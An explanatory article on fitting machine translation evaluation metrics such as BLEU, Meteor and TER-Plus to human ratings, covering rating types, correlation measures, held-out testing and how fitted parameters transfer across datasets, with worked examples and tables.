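# Do evaluation metrics tuned to human judgements generalise across tasks and datasets?

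## What does it mean to tune a metric to human judgements?

In language technology, an evaluation metric is a procedure that scores the quality of a machine-produced text without a human reading it. Most metrics compare this text, called the output, with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. Some metrics contain adjustable numbers, and tuning a metric means choosing those numbers so that its scores agree with human ratings. Much of the rated text that developers tune on comes from machine translation, particularly from WMT, a yearly conference that began as a workshop in 2006, so the examples here come from translation.

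Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each translate two sentences. The references are "The committee postponed the vote until Friday" and "She did not sign the contract". A rater scores every output from 0 to 100. A simple metric computes the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, matching each occurrence of a reference word at most once. The ratings below are invented, but the metric scores are calculated from the outputs and references.

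| Sentence | System | Output | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The panel put off the vote until Friday. | 90 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| 1 | B | The committee postponed the vote until Monday. | 60 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 1 | C | Committee is postponing vote to Monday. | 30 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2 | A | She did not sign the contract. | 100 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| 2 | B | She never signed the contract. | 90 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
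| 2 | C | She signed the contract. | 10 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The metric scores B's first translation, which has the wrong day, above A's, which is correct but worded differently. It also scores "She signed the contract" above "She never signed the contract". Real metrics are better but make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Why metrics stand in for raters, and what they count

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed automatic evaluation because human evaluation took weeks or months, while developers needed to check changes every day. Human evaluation is still slow. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators took 77.8 seconds per segment (roughly a paragraph) when they saw one translation at a time, and 53.7 seconds when they saw three side by side. At the faster rate, rating 1,000 segments from each of 20 systems takes about 300 hours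 for one language pair. WMT (2026) dropped English–Korean from its task on evaluation metrics because the organisers could not obtain human evaluations.

BLEU, the metric that Papineni and colleagues proposed, counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four it computes the share of the output's n-grams that occur in a reference. It also clips the counts: the output "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat", since the reference has only two instances of "the". Very short outputs would still score too well, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty. With p₁ to p₄ for the four shares, c for the total length of the outputs and r for that of the references,

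BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The metric chrF counts matching runs of characters, usually up to six long, and combines precision (how much of the output occurs in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference occurs in the output). It gives "signed" partial credit when the reference has "sign", whereas BLEU gives none. This helps with heavily inflected languages.

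### Kinds of human rating

"Agreement with human judgement" means little unless we know which kind of judgement was used. Translation researchers have used at least seven kinds of rating, and the same output can fare quite differently under each. The last column shows how each applies to system C's "She signed the contract".

| Rating | What the rater does | Result for the output |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Rates how much of the reference's meaning the output expresses, from 1 (none) to 5 (all) | 4 or 1, depending on the rater |
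| Fluency | Rates how well formed the output is, from 1 to 5, whatever it means | 5 |
| Ranking | Orders several outputs for one sentence, ties allowed | Last of three |
| HTER | Corrects the output with as few edits as possible; the score is edits divided by the number of words in the corrected text | 1/5 = 0.20 (one word added, as in "She never signed the contract") |
| DA (direct assessment) | Gives one score from 0 to 100 | 10 |
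| MQM (multidimensional quality metrics) | Marks each error with a category and a severity; a formula adds up the weights | One major error: 5 points |
| ESA (error span annotation) | Marks major and minor errors, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | One major omission, then 10 |

It can be unclear which adequacy score a translation should get. *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, by Denkowski and Lavie, gives the example of a translation that drops a negation. A rater could say it keeps "most" of the meaning, because one word is wrong, or "none", because the sentence now means the opposite. Denkowski and Lavie report low agreement between raters on the 2007 WMT data. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for adequacy, 0.25 for fluency and 0.37 for ranking. But rankings also pose a problem for tuning. Conflicting scores can be averaged,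 but when two rankings conflict, any metric must match one and miss the other, so they cancel out.

HTER replaces the rater's opinion with an edit count. By that count, "She signed the contract" (0.20) is better than "Committee is postponing vote to Monday", which is not much longer but needs at least three edits. The 0-to-100 ratings in the example rank the two in the opposite order. Metrics fitted to HTER and to DA therefore have somewhat different targets.

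MQM also has fitted numbers. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell them apart. Minor punctuation errors count 0.1, and a passage too garbled to annotate counts 25. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, point out that because MQM adds up these weights, the penalty grows with length. Repeating a text that has two major errors doubles its penalty, though its quality is the same. They designed ESA partly for this reason, and partly because an MQM rating can cost about ten times as much as a DA rating.

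### Measuring agreement

Measuring how well a metric's scores agree with human ratings is called meta-evaluation. The oldest common measure is Pearson's correlation. For human ratings hᵢ and metric scores mᵢ, with means h̄ and m̄,

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²].

Pearson's r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when the points lie on a falling straight line. For the six outputs in the example, r = 15.4 / 42.4 = 0.36, a weak correlation.

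Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. Kendall's correlation measures how often the metric and the human order a pair of outputs the same way. With C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement, and no ties, it equals (C − D)/(C + D). Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of pairs in agreement, C/(C + D). In the example, each sentence gives three pairs of outputs. The metric misorders A and B on the first sentence and B and C on the second, and orders the other four pairs correctly. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, and Kendall's correlation over the same pairs is 0.33.

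*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) recounts earlier research showing that a few outlying systems can distort Pearson's correlation. One terrible system that any metric can identify may produce a high r even if the metric orders all the good ones at random. WMT has since moved to pairwise measures. Its current measure for whole systems, soft pairwise accuracy, also accounts for how statistically certain each difference between two systems is.

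### Single texts and whole systems

So far the example has measured agreement on single outputs, which is called segment-level agreement. Developers often want to know which system is better on average, so they average each system's scores and measure agreement on the averages. This is called system-level agreement.

| System | Average human rating | Average metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0.81 |
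| B | 75 | 0.73 |
| C | 20 | 0.54 |

The same metric on the same outputs now orders all three pairs of systems correctly, and Pearson's correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.999, although a correlation over only three systems is unreliable. The errors cancelled because B's score was too high on the first sentence and too low on the second. Papineni and colleagues relied on this effect when they wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set. But errors cancel only when they go in both directions, so averaging doesn't remove the error if a metric scores one system too low on every sentence because of its style.

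The rankings of metrics at system level and segment level can be nearly opposite. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, sorted metrics into statistically distinguishable groups. GPT-4.1, a general language model prompted to score translations, was in the first group at system level and the eighteenth at segment level. chrF, an older metric that counts characters, was in the fourth group at system level and the second at segment level.

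Segment-level correlation can be calculated by comparing translations of the same sentence, by pooling all outputs, or by following one system across many sentences. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists English–Russian results from 2022 for two versions of MetricX, a neural metric, that are the same size. The version fitted to DA ratings ranks first when translations of the same sentence are compared, sixth on pooled outputs and eighth within systems. The version fitted to MQM ratings ranks second, first and first. Because the grouping can change which metric ranks first, a reported correlation is incomplete unless it says which grouping was used.

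### Tuning and held-out data

Tuning is an optimisation problem. Write m_θ for a metric whose parameters are θ, D for a set of rated outputs, h for their human ratings and Agr for the chosen measure of agreement. The tuned parameters are

θ* = argmax_θ Agr(m_θ(D), h(D)).

When a metric has only a few parameters, developers can tune it by having a computer try a grid of values. Denkowski and Lavie did this for the seven parameters of Meteor-Next, a version of the translation metric Meteor. For adequacy and HTER, they maximised Pearson's correlation, weighted by sentence length. For rankings, they maximised the proportion of human pairwise choices that the metric reproduced. Metrics like this are called tuned, while trained metrics, such as COMET, are neural networks whose weights developers fit to ratings. BLEU and chrF count as untrained, although the distinction is not entirely strict, because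 Papineni and colleagues also used human judgements when designing BLEU. They stopped at four-word sequences because that length gave the best correlation with their raters, although three and five were about as good.

The toy metric measures precision and has no parameters. We can add one, w, by defining a new score as (1 − w) × precision + w × recall. On the six outputs, the new score's Pearson correlation with human judgements is 0.36 at w = 0, 0.51 at w = 0.5 and 0.62 at w = 1. The search picks w = 1, which is recall alone.

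The tuned metric can rank translations wrongly on a sentence that was not used to fit it. Suppose the reference is "The shop opens at nine". One system writes "The shop will open at nine", which a rater scores at 95. Another writes "The shop opens at nine and closes at noon", which the rater scores at 40 because the closing time is invented. The tuned metric gives 0.80 to the good translation and 1.00 to the bad one. The original metric, with w = 0, gives them 0.67 and 0.56, which is the correct order. None of the six outputs used for fitting had an added clause, so they gave no evidence against relying on recall.

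This is why researchers report agreement on held-out data, which are rated examples they didn't use to fit the metric. Agreement on the fitting data mostly reflects how flexible the metric is. WMT keeps the two sets separate through its schedule. For the 2026 task, WMT (2026) closed submissions on 2 August and expected the human judgements around September, so no entrant could have fitted a metric to them.

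### Ways in which new data can differ

Testing a tuned metric on a random held-out sample from the same collection is a mild test. It checks that the metric's agreement with human judgements isn't just luck in the examples used for tuning, but the raters, languages and systems stay the same. A harder test is transfer, which means agreement with human judgements on a different kind of data. It is useful to distinguish six such differences.

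- The kind of rating may change. WMT's archive holds rankings for 2008–2015, DA for 2016–2022, MQM for 2020–2024 and ESA for 2025, and in 2026 the conference moved to the side-by-side version of ESA.
- The raters may change while the scale does not. Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score ten Chinese–English systems from 0 to 6. One system came first with the crowd and seventh with the professionals.
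- The language may be new. Some language pairs in the 2026 task have no earlier ratings at all.
- The task may change, for example from translation to summarisation, where a good output can leave most of the source out.
- The subject matter may change. The 2025 test data covered news, short stories, social media and video transcripts.
- The systems may change, and their mistakes with them. Lavie and colleagues mention language models that add unwanted text or answer in the wrong language.

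Real tests seldom change one of these at a time. In 2025, chrF and two other metrics that use no human ratings outperformed the trained metrics at segment level. Lavie and colleagues could only suggest possible explanations: harder source texts, longer and fewer segments, and a wider range of languages.

### Two questions that people confuse

Tuning can generalise in two senses, and neither implies the other. The best parameter values can stay the same on new data, or a metric that keeps its original values can still agree with human judgements on that data.

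In Denkowski and Lavie's results, the tuned values changed between datasets but agreement with human judgements barely did. When they tuned Meteor-Next to WMT's 2008 rankings, the best value of the parameter that shifts weight from precision to recall was 0.95; for the 2009 rankings it was 0.75. Yet the version tuned on 2008 reproduced 62.1% of the 2009 choices, compared with 62.9% for the version tuned on 2009 and 51.0% for BLEU. Agreement was nearly flat around its peak, so small changes in the data could move the peak a long way with little loss of agreement. The toy metric is an extreme case, because its pairwise accuracy on the six outputs is 4/6 for every value of w.

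BLEU's formula is fixed, but its agreement with human raters can still vary. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that BLEU was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately correlated with the ratings in the other direction. MetricX and COMET agreed with the raters much better, although neither was fitted on any Esperanto data.

Someone who wants to score new translations needs the metric's scores to agree with human judgements, and can accept parameters that would change if the metric were tuned again. But the parameters must be stable for anyone to draw conclusions about people from them, such as that raters care more about missing content than about added content.

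## How were Meteor's parameters fitted?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released Meteor in 2004. Its early versions have only three parameters, so we can work out by hand how each one affects a score. The developers first chose the values by experiment, and Lavie and Agarwal (2007) later fitted them to human ratings.

### Matching the words

Meteor first aligns the output with the reference. It pairs words in one with words in the other, and no word can be in more than one pair. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, describe three stages, each of which only considers words that are still unpaired:

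- The exact stage pairs identical words.
- The stem stage strips word endings and pairs words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers".
- The synonym stage looks words up in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It pairs two words if any sense of one is in the same group as any sense of the other, even if the sentence uses a different sense.

When the words can be paired in several ways, for example because "the" occurs twice, Meteor keeps the largest set of pairs. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one that better preserves word order. When there are several references, Meteor scores the output against each and keeps the best score.

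Looser matching raised Meteor's correlation with human ratings. Banerjee and Lavie tested the metric on 664 Arabic sentences that six systems had translated into English. The average segment-level Pearson correlation was 0.312 with exact matches only, 0.329 with stems added and 0.347 with synonyms as well.

### The formula

Precision P and recall R are the matched words as a share of the output and of the reference. Meteor then computes

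Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

score = (1 − penalty) × Fmean.

The parameter α sets the balance between precision and recall, with higher values giving more weight to recall. This is easy to read backwards because α multiplies P in the denominator, but at α = 1 the P cancels and Fmean equals recall. At α = 0, Fmean equals precision.

When α is high, Fmean penalises missing words much more than extra ones. For example, if the reference is "rain delayed our flight until noon", the output "rain delayed our flight" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/6. The output "heavy rain delayed our flight until noon on Monday" has a precision of 6/9 and a recall of 1. At α = 0.5, both have an Fmean of 0.80. At α = 0.9, the short output drops to 0.69 and the long one rises to 0.95.

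The penalty accounts for word order. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. If the output copies the reference exactly, there is one chunk. If no two matched words are adjacent in both texts, there are as many chunks as matches. Fragmentation is the number of chunks divided by the number of matches.

The parameter γ is the largest possible penalty, which applies when fragmentation is 1. β controls how fast the penalty shrinks as fragmentation falls. Halving the fragmentation multiplies the penalty by 1/8 at β = 3, by 1/2 at β = 1, and by about 0.71 at β = 0.5.

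Meteor scores a whole system by applying its formula to the total matches, chunks and words over the test set, rather than by averaging the segment scores.

The 2004 values were α = 0.9, β = 3.0 and γ = 0.5. The high α is consistent with an earlier result. *The significance of recall in automatic metrics for MT evaluation* (Lavie, Sagae and Jayaraman, 2004) found that correlation with human ratings was highest when recall had almost all the weight. Banerjee and Lavie write that they chose the penalty's constants after some experiments on development data and had not yet trained them. So even the original Meteor was loosely fitted to data.

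### A worked example

Consider two outputs for the same reference, "rain delayed our flight until noon".

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | until noon our flight rain delayed | rain delayed our flight past dusk |
| Matches | 6 | 4 |
| Chunks | 3 | 1 |
| P and R | 1 and 1 | 4/6 and 4/6 |
| Fmean | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Fragmentation | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Penalty, 2004 values | 0.5 × 0.50³ = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.25³ = 0.01 |
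| Score, 2004 values | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Output A has all the right words in a scrambled order. Output B reads well but gives the wrong time. With the 2004 parameter values, A scores much higher than B.

Lavie and Agarwal fitted α = 0.86, β = 0.5 and γ = 1.0 to adequacy ratings of French translations. Nobody proposed these values for English, and they serve here only to show how sensitive the formula is. With them, the penalty becomes √0.50 = 0.71 for A and √0.25 = 0.50 for B. A then scores 0.29 and B scores 0.33, which reverses their order. The change in α has no effect because precision equals recall in both outputs.

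Someone rating fluency would prefer B, and someone rating adequacy might prefer A if they could understand it, so neither order is clearly wrong.

The borrowed values also change what counts as a good score. An exact copy of the six-word reference has one chunk and six matches, so it scores 0.998 with the 2004 values but only 0.59 with the French ones. An exact copy of a 25-word reference would score 0.80 with the French values. A Meteor score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which parameters produced it. Fitting to Pearson's correlation doesn't keep scores on a familiar scale, because the correlation doesn't change when every output's score is shifted or rescaled equally.

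### The 2007 fitting

Lavie and Agarwal fitted the English parameters to ratings from the 2003 Arabic–English evaluation of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This set has 3,978 judgements of six systems. They tested the fitted parameters on the 2004 evaluation, which has 347 judgements of five systems. Each translation had ratings for adequacy and fluency, and they fitted separate sets of parameters to adequacy, fluency and their sum.

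Some raters are harsher than others, so Lavie and Agarwal normalised the ratings to give them similar distributions. If a translation had several ratings, they took the average. They then searched for the best parameters by hill climbing, which starts from some set of values, makes small changes and keeps those that raise the correlation, until no small change helps. It is fast, but it can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one.

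To avoid overfitting, they ran the search six times, leaving out a different system each time and pooling the segments of the other five. The final value of each parameter was its mean over the six runs. This makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one system, but the parameters could still be overfitted to what all six have in common, such as the raters, the source texts or the state of translation technology in 2003.

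| Fitted to | α | β | γ | Penalty on output A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 values | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Adequacy | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Sum | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

All three numbers went down, but it is risky to interpret one without the others. Although γ fell, the last column, calculated from the formula, shows that the word-order penalty for output A increased. Because β fell from 3 to 1 or less, moderately scrambled outputs are penalised more than before. The 2004 penalty is harsher only when fragmentation is above 0.65 (compared with the adequacy values) or 0.89 (compared with the fluency values). Real outputs can be well below both thresholds. The sample output in Denkowski's manual for *Meteor 1.5* has 20,118 chunks and about 45,400 matched words, a fragmentation of 0.44.

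Lavie and Agarwal note that γ is higher for fluency than for adequacy, as one would expect if raters link fluency to word order. The full formula supports this, since the fluency version has the larger penalty at every level of fragmentation. All three fitted versions still rank output A above output B.

### How much did fitting help?

For the test, Lavie and Agarwal computed the segment-level Pearson correlation within each of the five systems from 2004 and averaged the results.

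| Correlation with | 2004 values | Fitted to adequacy | Fitted to fluency | Fitted to sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy ratings | 0.6123 | 0.6171 | 0.6191 | 0.6191 |
| Fluency ratings | 0.4355 | 0.4354 | 0.4502 | 0.4425 |
| Sum of the two | 0.5704 | 0.5729 | 0.5818 | 0.5778 |

Fitting to adequacy raised the correlation with adequacy from 0.6123 to 0.6171. Fitting to fluency raised it slightly more, to 0.6191. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the adequacy ratings that a linear relation with Meteor accounts for, and fitting to fluency raised this share from 37.5% to 38.3%. The largest gain in the table is 0.015, for fluency.

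These improvements are small compared with others the same group had reported. On the 2003 Arabic data, Banerjee and Lavie got a correlation of 0.287 using precision alone and 0.334 using recall alone. When they normalised the human ratings, without changing the metric, Meteor's correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.403.

Changing the test data had an even larger effect. With the same 2004 values, Meteor's correlation with combined adequacy and fluency was 0.403 on the 2003 data and 0.570 on the 2004 data. This gap is more than ten times the largest gain from fitting, although the comparison is not exact because the two experiments normalised the ratings differently. The higher correlation could be mistaken for a large improvement in Meteor between the papers.

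Lavie and Agarwal report that the differences in correlation are all significant at the 95% level, according to bootstrap sampling, which repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the data. It is hard to see how the difference between 0.4355 and 0.4354 could be significant. Significance is more plausible for the other differences, even though a correlation of 0.61 measured on 347 judgements has a standard error of about 0.03, several times the gain in adequacy. All the versions score the same translations, so much of the error is common to them and cancels when we compare them. A small difference can therefore be statistically reliable on those translations, but a bootstrap of the same data can't show whether it would recur with other systems and raters.

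The developers had already chosen reasonable values by hand in 2004, so fitting had less room to improve them. The small gain doesn't mean the parameters are unimportant, as the French values showed.

### Why did the "wrong" rating do better?

The version fitted to fluency is the best in every row, though it ties with the sum version on adequacy. The version fitted to adequacy is the worst of the three fitted versions in every row, even on adequacy ratings, where we would expect it to agree best.

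Part of the explanation is that raters don't separate the two qualities well. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) found in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* that raters' scores for the two were highly correlated in the 2007 WMT evaluation, and suggested that the distinction between adequacy and fluency might be false. Denkowski and Lavie give two reasons for the overlap. Raters can't get much meaning out of a very disfluent translation, so they give it a low adequacy score too. And a translation that conveys all the meaning usually has to be nearly fluent, since small changes in word order or word endings can change what a sentence means.

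This overlap explains why fitting to fluency did no harm to agreement on adequacy, but not why it did better. The penalties may be the reason. From the smallest penalty on output A to the largest, the four versions are the 2004 values, adequacy, sum and fluency. Their test correlations rise in the same order in every row, apart from one tie and the 0.0001 difference. The 2004 data may have favoured a stronger word-order penalty than the 2003 data did, whichever rating was the target. This is only a guess, because there are just four versions and they also differ in α.

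Fitting and testing also used different correlations. The search maximised correlation over the pooled segments of five systems, which partly reflects how well a metric tells good systems from bad ones. The test measured correlation within each system, which excludes differences between systems, so the parameters the search found were not necessarily the best for the test.

Chance could also plausibly explain a difference as small as 0.002. Callison-Burch and colleagues tested adequacy and fluency versions of a different metric, by Liu and Gildea, which combines several existing metrics using weights fitted to the 2006 WMT ratings. For translations into English, the adequacy version had the higher system-level correlation with both adequacy (0.651 against 0.644) and fluency (0.657 against 0.653). For translations into other languages, the fluency version had the higher correlation with both.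 So in both directions, one version did worse than the other on its own rating.

According to *The METEOR metric for automatic evaluation of machine translation* (Lavie and Denkowski, 2009), versions 0.6 and 0.7 of Meteor used the parameter values fitted to the sum of adequacy and fluency scores, although those fitted to fluency alone had done better on the test data. That was a sound decision if the aim was to keep the test fair, because choosing parameters by their test results makes the test data part of the fitting.

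### More parameters

In 2005 Meteor gave a synonym as much credit as an identical word. Banerjee and Lavie thought this crude, and suggested that "computer" might match "computers" with a weight of 0.8 and "workstation" with a weight of 0.3. *Extending the METEOR Machine Translation Evaluation Metric to the Phrase Level* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2010) introduced such weights in Meteor-Next. They fixed the weight of an exact match at 1 and fitted the weights of stem, synonym and paraphrase matches. Paraphrase matches were new, and used a table of equivalent phrases to match phrases of several words.

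Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, added the parameter δ, which weights content words against function words such as "the" and "of". They counted a word as a function word if it made up at least one in a thousand words of a large collection of text, which gave a list of 93 for English. Precision became

P = Σᵢ wᵢ(δcᵢ + (1 − δ)fᵢ) / (δC + (1 − δ)F),

where wᵢ is the weight of match type i, cᵢ and fᵢ are the numbers of content and function words in the output that it matches, and C and F are the output's total numbers of content and function words. Recall uses the same formula with counts from the reference. The rest of the score stayed as before, and Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, kept this form.

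Without δ, an output that drops either "our" or "flight" from "rain delayed our flight until noon" has a recall of 5/6, or 0.83. If "our" and "until" count as function words, setting δ to 0.75 raises recall to 0.93 for the output that drops "our" and lowers it to 0.79 for the one that drops "flight".

Later versions also replaced hill climbing with an exhaustive search over a grid of values. This is practical because the alignment doesn't depend on the parameters being searched. According to Denkowski's manual, the program aligns each output once, stores the counts, and recalculates only the score for each setting. A grid search can't get stuck on a local peak, although it can miss a better value between grid points. The developers used it to refit Meteor to rankings and HTER, and for several languages.

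Adding parameters can make a metric fit its tuning data more closely without improving it on new data. In 2011 Denkowski and Lavie tuned Meteor 1.3 on the 2009 WMT rankings and tested it on the 2010 rankings. Compared with version 1.2, its Kendall correlation for English rose from 0.258 to 0.276 on the tuning data and from 0.320 to 0.343 on the test data. For German it rose from 0.152 to 0.180 on the tuning data but fell from 0.170 to 0.155 on the test data. Czech followed the same pattern as German, with a smaller drop. Version 1.3 also processed punctuation differently and had cleaner paraphrase tables, so the added parameter, δ, was not the only change.

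Denkowski and Lavie described the German and Czech results as overfitting, which they thought was probably due to noisier translations and the small number of systems translating into these languages. They tuned the released version on both years together. This gave the search more varied data, but neither year could then serve as a held-out test of the final parameters.

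## Do parameters fitted to one kind of rating predict another?

Lavie and Agarwal's fluency parameters predicted adequacy ratings slightly better than their adequacy parameters did. This is weak evidence of transfer, because raters barely distinguish fluency from adequacy. Rankings and HTER differ more from these ratings, because raters don't assign scores in either. Between 2008 and 2010, developers refitted two metrics to these judgements. Both metrics had few enough parameters that we can see which ones changed and how much the changes mattered.

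### Refitting Meteor to rankings

WMT collected only rankings in 2008, so Agarwal and Lavie refitted Meteor's three parameters to the 2007 rankings (*Meteor, m-bleu and m-ter*, 2008). Those rankings covered 365 sentences for English and between 208 and 334 for each of German, French and Spanish.

The rankings came as choices between two outputs, which Agarwal and Lavie had to turn into a full order for each sentence. They threw out the ties and sorted the outputs so that each preferred one came before the one it beat. If the choices went in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), every output in the circle got the same rank. For each sentence they then computed Spearman's correlation between the human order and Meteor's,

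r = 1 − 6ΣD² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of outputs and D is the difference between an output's two ranks. If Meteor swaps the top two of four outputs, for example, ΣD² is 2 and r is 0.8.

They searched a grid of parameter values for the highest average correlation. To estimate performance fairly, they used three-fold cross-validation, fitting the parameters on two thirds of the data, testing them on the remaining third, and repeating this until each third had served as the test set.

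| Target language | Correlation, earlier parameters | Correlation, refitted | New α, β, γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.381 | 0.402 | 0.95, 0.5, 0.45 |
| German | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.90, 3.0, 0.15 |
| French | 0.299 | 0.364 | 0.90, 0.5, 0.55 |
| Spanish | 0.202 | 0.219 | 0.90, 0.5, 0.55 |

Agarwal and Lavie concluded from the high values of α that rankings depend almost entirely on recall. The word-order penalty shows no such clear pattern. At a fragmentation of 0.44, the level in the Meteor manual's sample output, the English penalty rose from 0.14 to 0.30, while the German penalty fell from 0.50 to 0.01.

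The gains show that the earlier parameters were not the best ones for the 2007 rankings, but the kind of rating may not be the reason. The earlier English values came from Arabic–English translations from 2003, while the rankings covered other source languages and newer systems. Refitting to adequacy scores for the 2007 translations might have helped just as much.

The ranking version had mixed results in the open evaluations that Lavie and Denkowski list. For translation into English at WMT 2009, its average system-level correlation with human rankings was 0.75, against 0.66 for Meteor 0.7, which kept the adequacy-and-fluency parameters. But Meteor 0.6 has the same parameters as 0.7 and reached 0.72, so much of that gap is probably due to something other than the parameters. In NIST's 2008 MetricsMATR evaluation, people chose which of two translations they preferred, a task close to ranking.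 The ranking version did slightly worse than Meteor 0.7 on these preferences, with a segment-level correlation of 0.357 against 0.373. It also did worse on adequacy, with 0.710 against 0.737.

### Ten edit costs

The second metric is based on TER (translation edit rate), which counts the edits that turn an output into the reference and divides by the reference's length. The edits are insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts of whole phrases, and each counts as one edit. HTER is TER with a person's corrected version of the output as the reference.

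Snover, Madnani and colleagues (2009), in *Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?*, introduced TER-Plus, in which every kind of edit has its own adjustable cost. TER-Plus also has three new edits, for words that share a stem, for synonyms and for paraphrases. Replacing a phrase with a paraphrase costs

w₁ + e × (w₂ log p + w₃p + w₄),

where e is the cost of editing one phrase into the other word by word and p is the estimated probability that one paraphrases the other. With these four weights and six other costs, TER-Plus has ten free numbers. An exact match always costs 0.

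Snover and colleagues first aligned outputs and references using costs they had already fitted to adequacy ratings from 2006. They kept those alignments and used hill climbing to find the costs that best predicted adequacy, fluency and HTER. Their results therefore include two sets of adequacy costs, fitted to different data. In this table, an insertion is an extra word in the output, and a deletion is a missing one.

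| Edit | Adequacy (2006 data) | Adequacy (2002 data) | Fluency (2002 data) | HTER (2007 data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Deletion | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| Substitution | 1.56 | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Same stem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Synonym | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shift | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.07 |

For the earlier reference "rain delayed our flight until noon", the output "rain delayed our flight" lacks two words, and "heavy rain delayed our flight until noon on Monday" has three extra ones. With the 2002 adequacy costs, the short output's total is 2 × 1.42 = 2.84 and the long one's is 3 × 0.18 = 0.54. With the HTER costs, the totals are 1.52 and 2.52, so the short output becomes the better one.

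The two tasks plausibly explain this difference. HTER counts one edit whether an editor deletes an extra word or adds a missing one. Denkowski and Lavie suggest that adequacy raters tend to read the reference first and then look for its content in the output, so they notice what is missing more than what is extra.

The stem cost follows from how TER counts edits. TER treats "sign" in place of "signed" as a full substitution, so any metric fitted to HTER will penalise it, however serious a reader would consider the error. The synonym cost is harder to explain, since an editor can leave a correct synonym alone. Perhaps many of WordNet's synonyms were wrong in context.

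Snover and colleagues also point out that the shift cost is more than twice as high for fluency as for adequacy (0.43 against 0.19), which would fit with word order mattering more to fluency. But the cost fitted to the 2006 adequacy ratings is 0.56, higher than either. The fitting procedure differed slightly, because the later fits kept the alignments fixed. Still, the costs fitted to the two sets of adequacy ratings differ more than those for fluency and adequacy, so the gap between fluency and adequacy is weak evidence about the role of word order.

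The HTER comparison is also confounded by a difference in systems, as Snover and colleagues acknowledge. The adequacy and fluency ratings covered 7,452 segments from ten systems from 2002, while the HTER scores covered 16,267 segments from six state-of-the-art systems, each of which combined the outputs of several others. Nobody had released adequacy or fluency ratings for the newer translations, so they couldn't separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the systems. The 2006 column helps a little, because its systems were only about a year older than the HTER ones and the penalty for deletions was still over five times the penalty for insertions.

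Costs fitted to one kind of rating can predict others well, even when the best costs for each differ. Snover and colleagues entered TER-Plus in the MetricsMATR evaluation with costs fitted only to the 2006 adequacy ratings. The evaluation tested it against preference, fluency, adequacy and HTER, in several languages and genres. Ranked by Pearson's correlation, TER-Plus had the best average rank of the 39 metrics, about 6th, while plain TER averaged about 16th. We can't tell from this result how much better costs fitted to each kind of rating would have done.

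### One metric, six datasets

Denkowski and Lavie tested whether parameters fitted to one kind of rating predict another, using two datasets for each of three kinds: adequacy scores from NIST's 2008 and 2009 evaluations, rankings from WMT 2008 and 2009, and HTER scores from phases 2 and 3 of GALE, a US research programme. They fitted Meteor-Next to each dataset and tested each of the six versions on all six datasets.

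These are some of the fitted values. The last column, calculated from Meteor's formula, gives the word-order penalty at a fragmentation of 0.44.

| Fitted to | α | β | γ | Weight of a stem match | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy 2008 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Adequacy 2009 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rankings 2008 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Rankings 2009 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
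| HTER phase 2 | 0.65 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| HTER phase 3 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The low stem weight for HTER agrees with the TER-Plus result and appears in both phases. The balance between missing and extra words is less consistent. The version fitted to 2008 adequacy scores has an α of 0.60, the same as one of the HTER versions, so fitting to adequacy ratings does not always produce a strong preference for recall.

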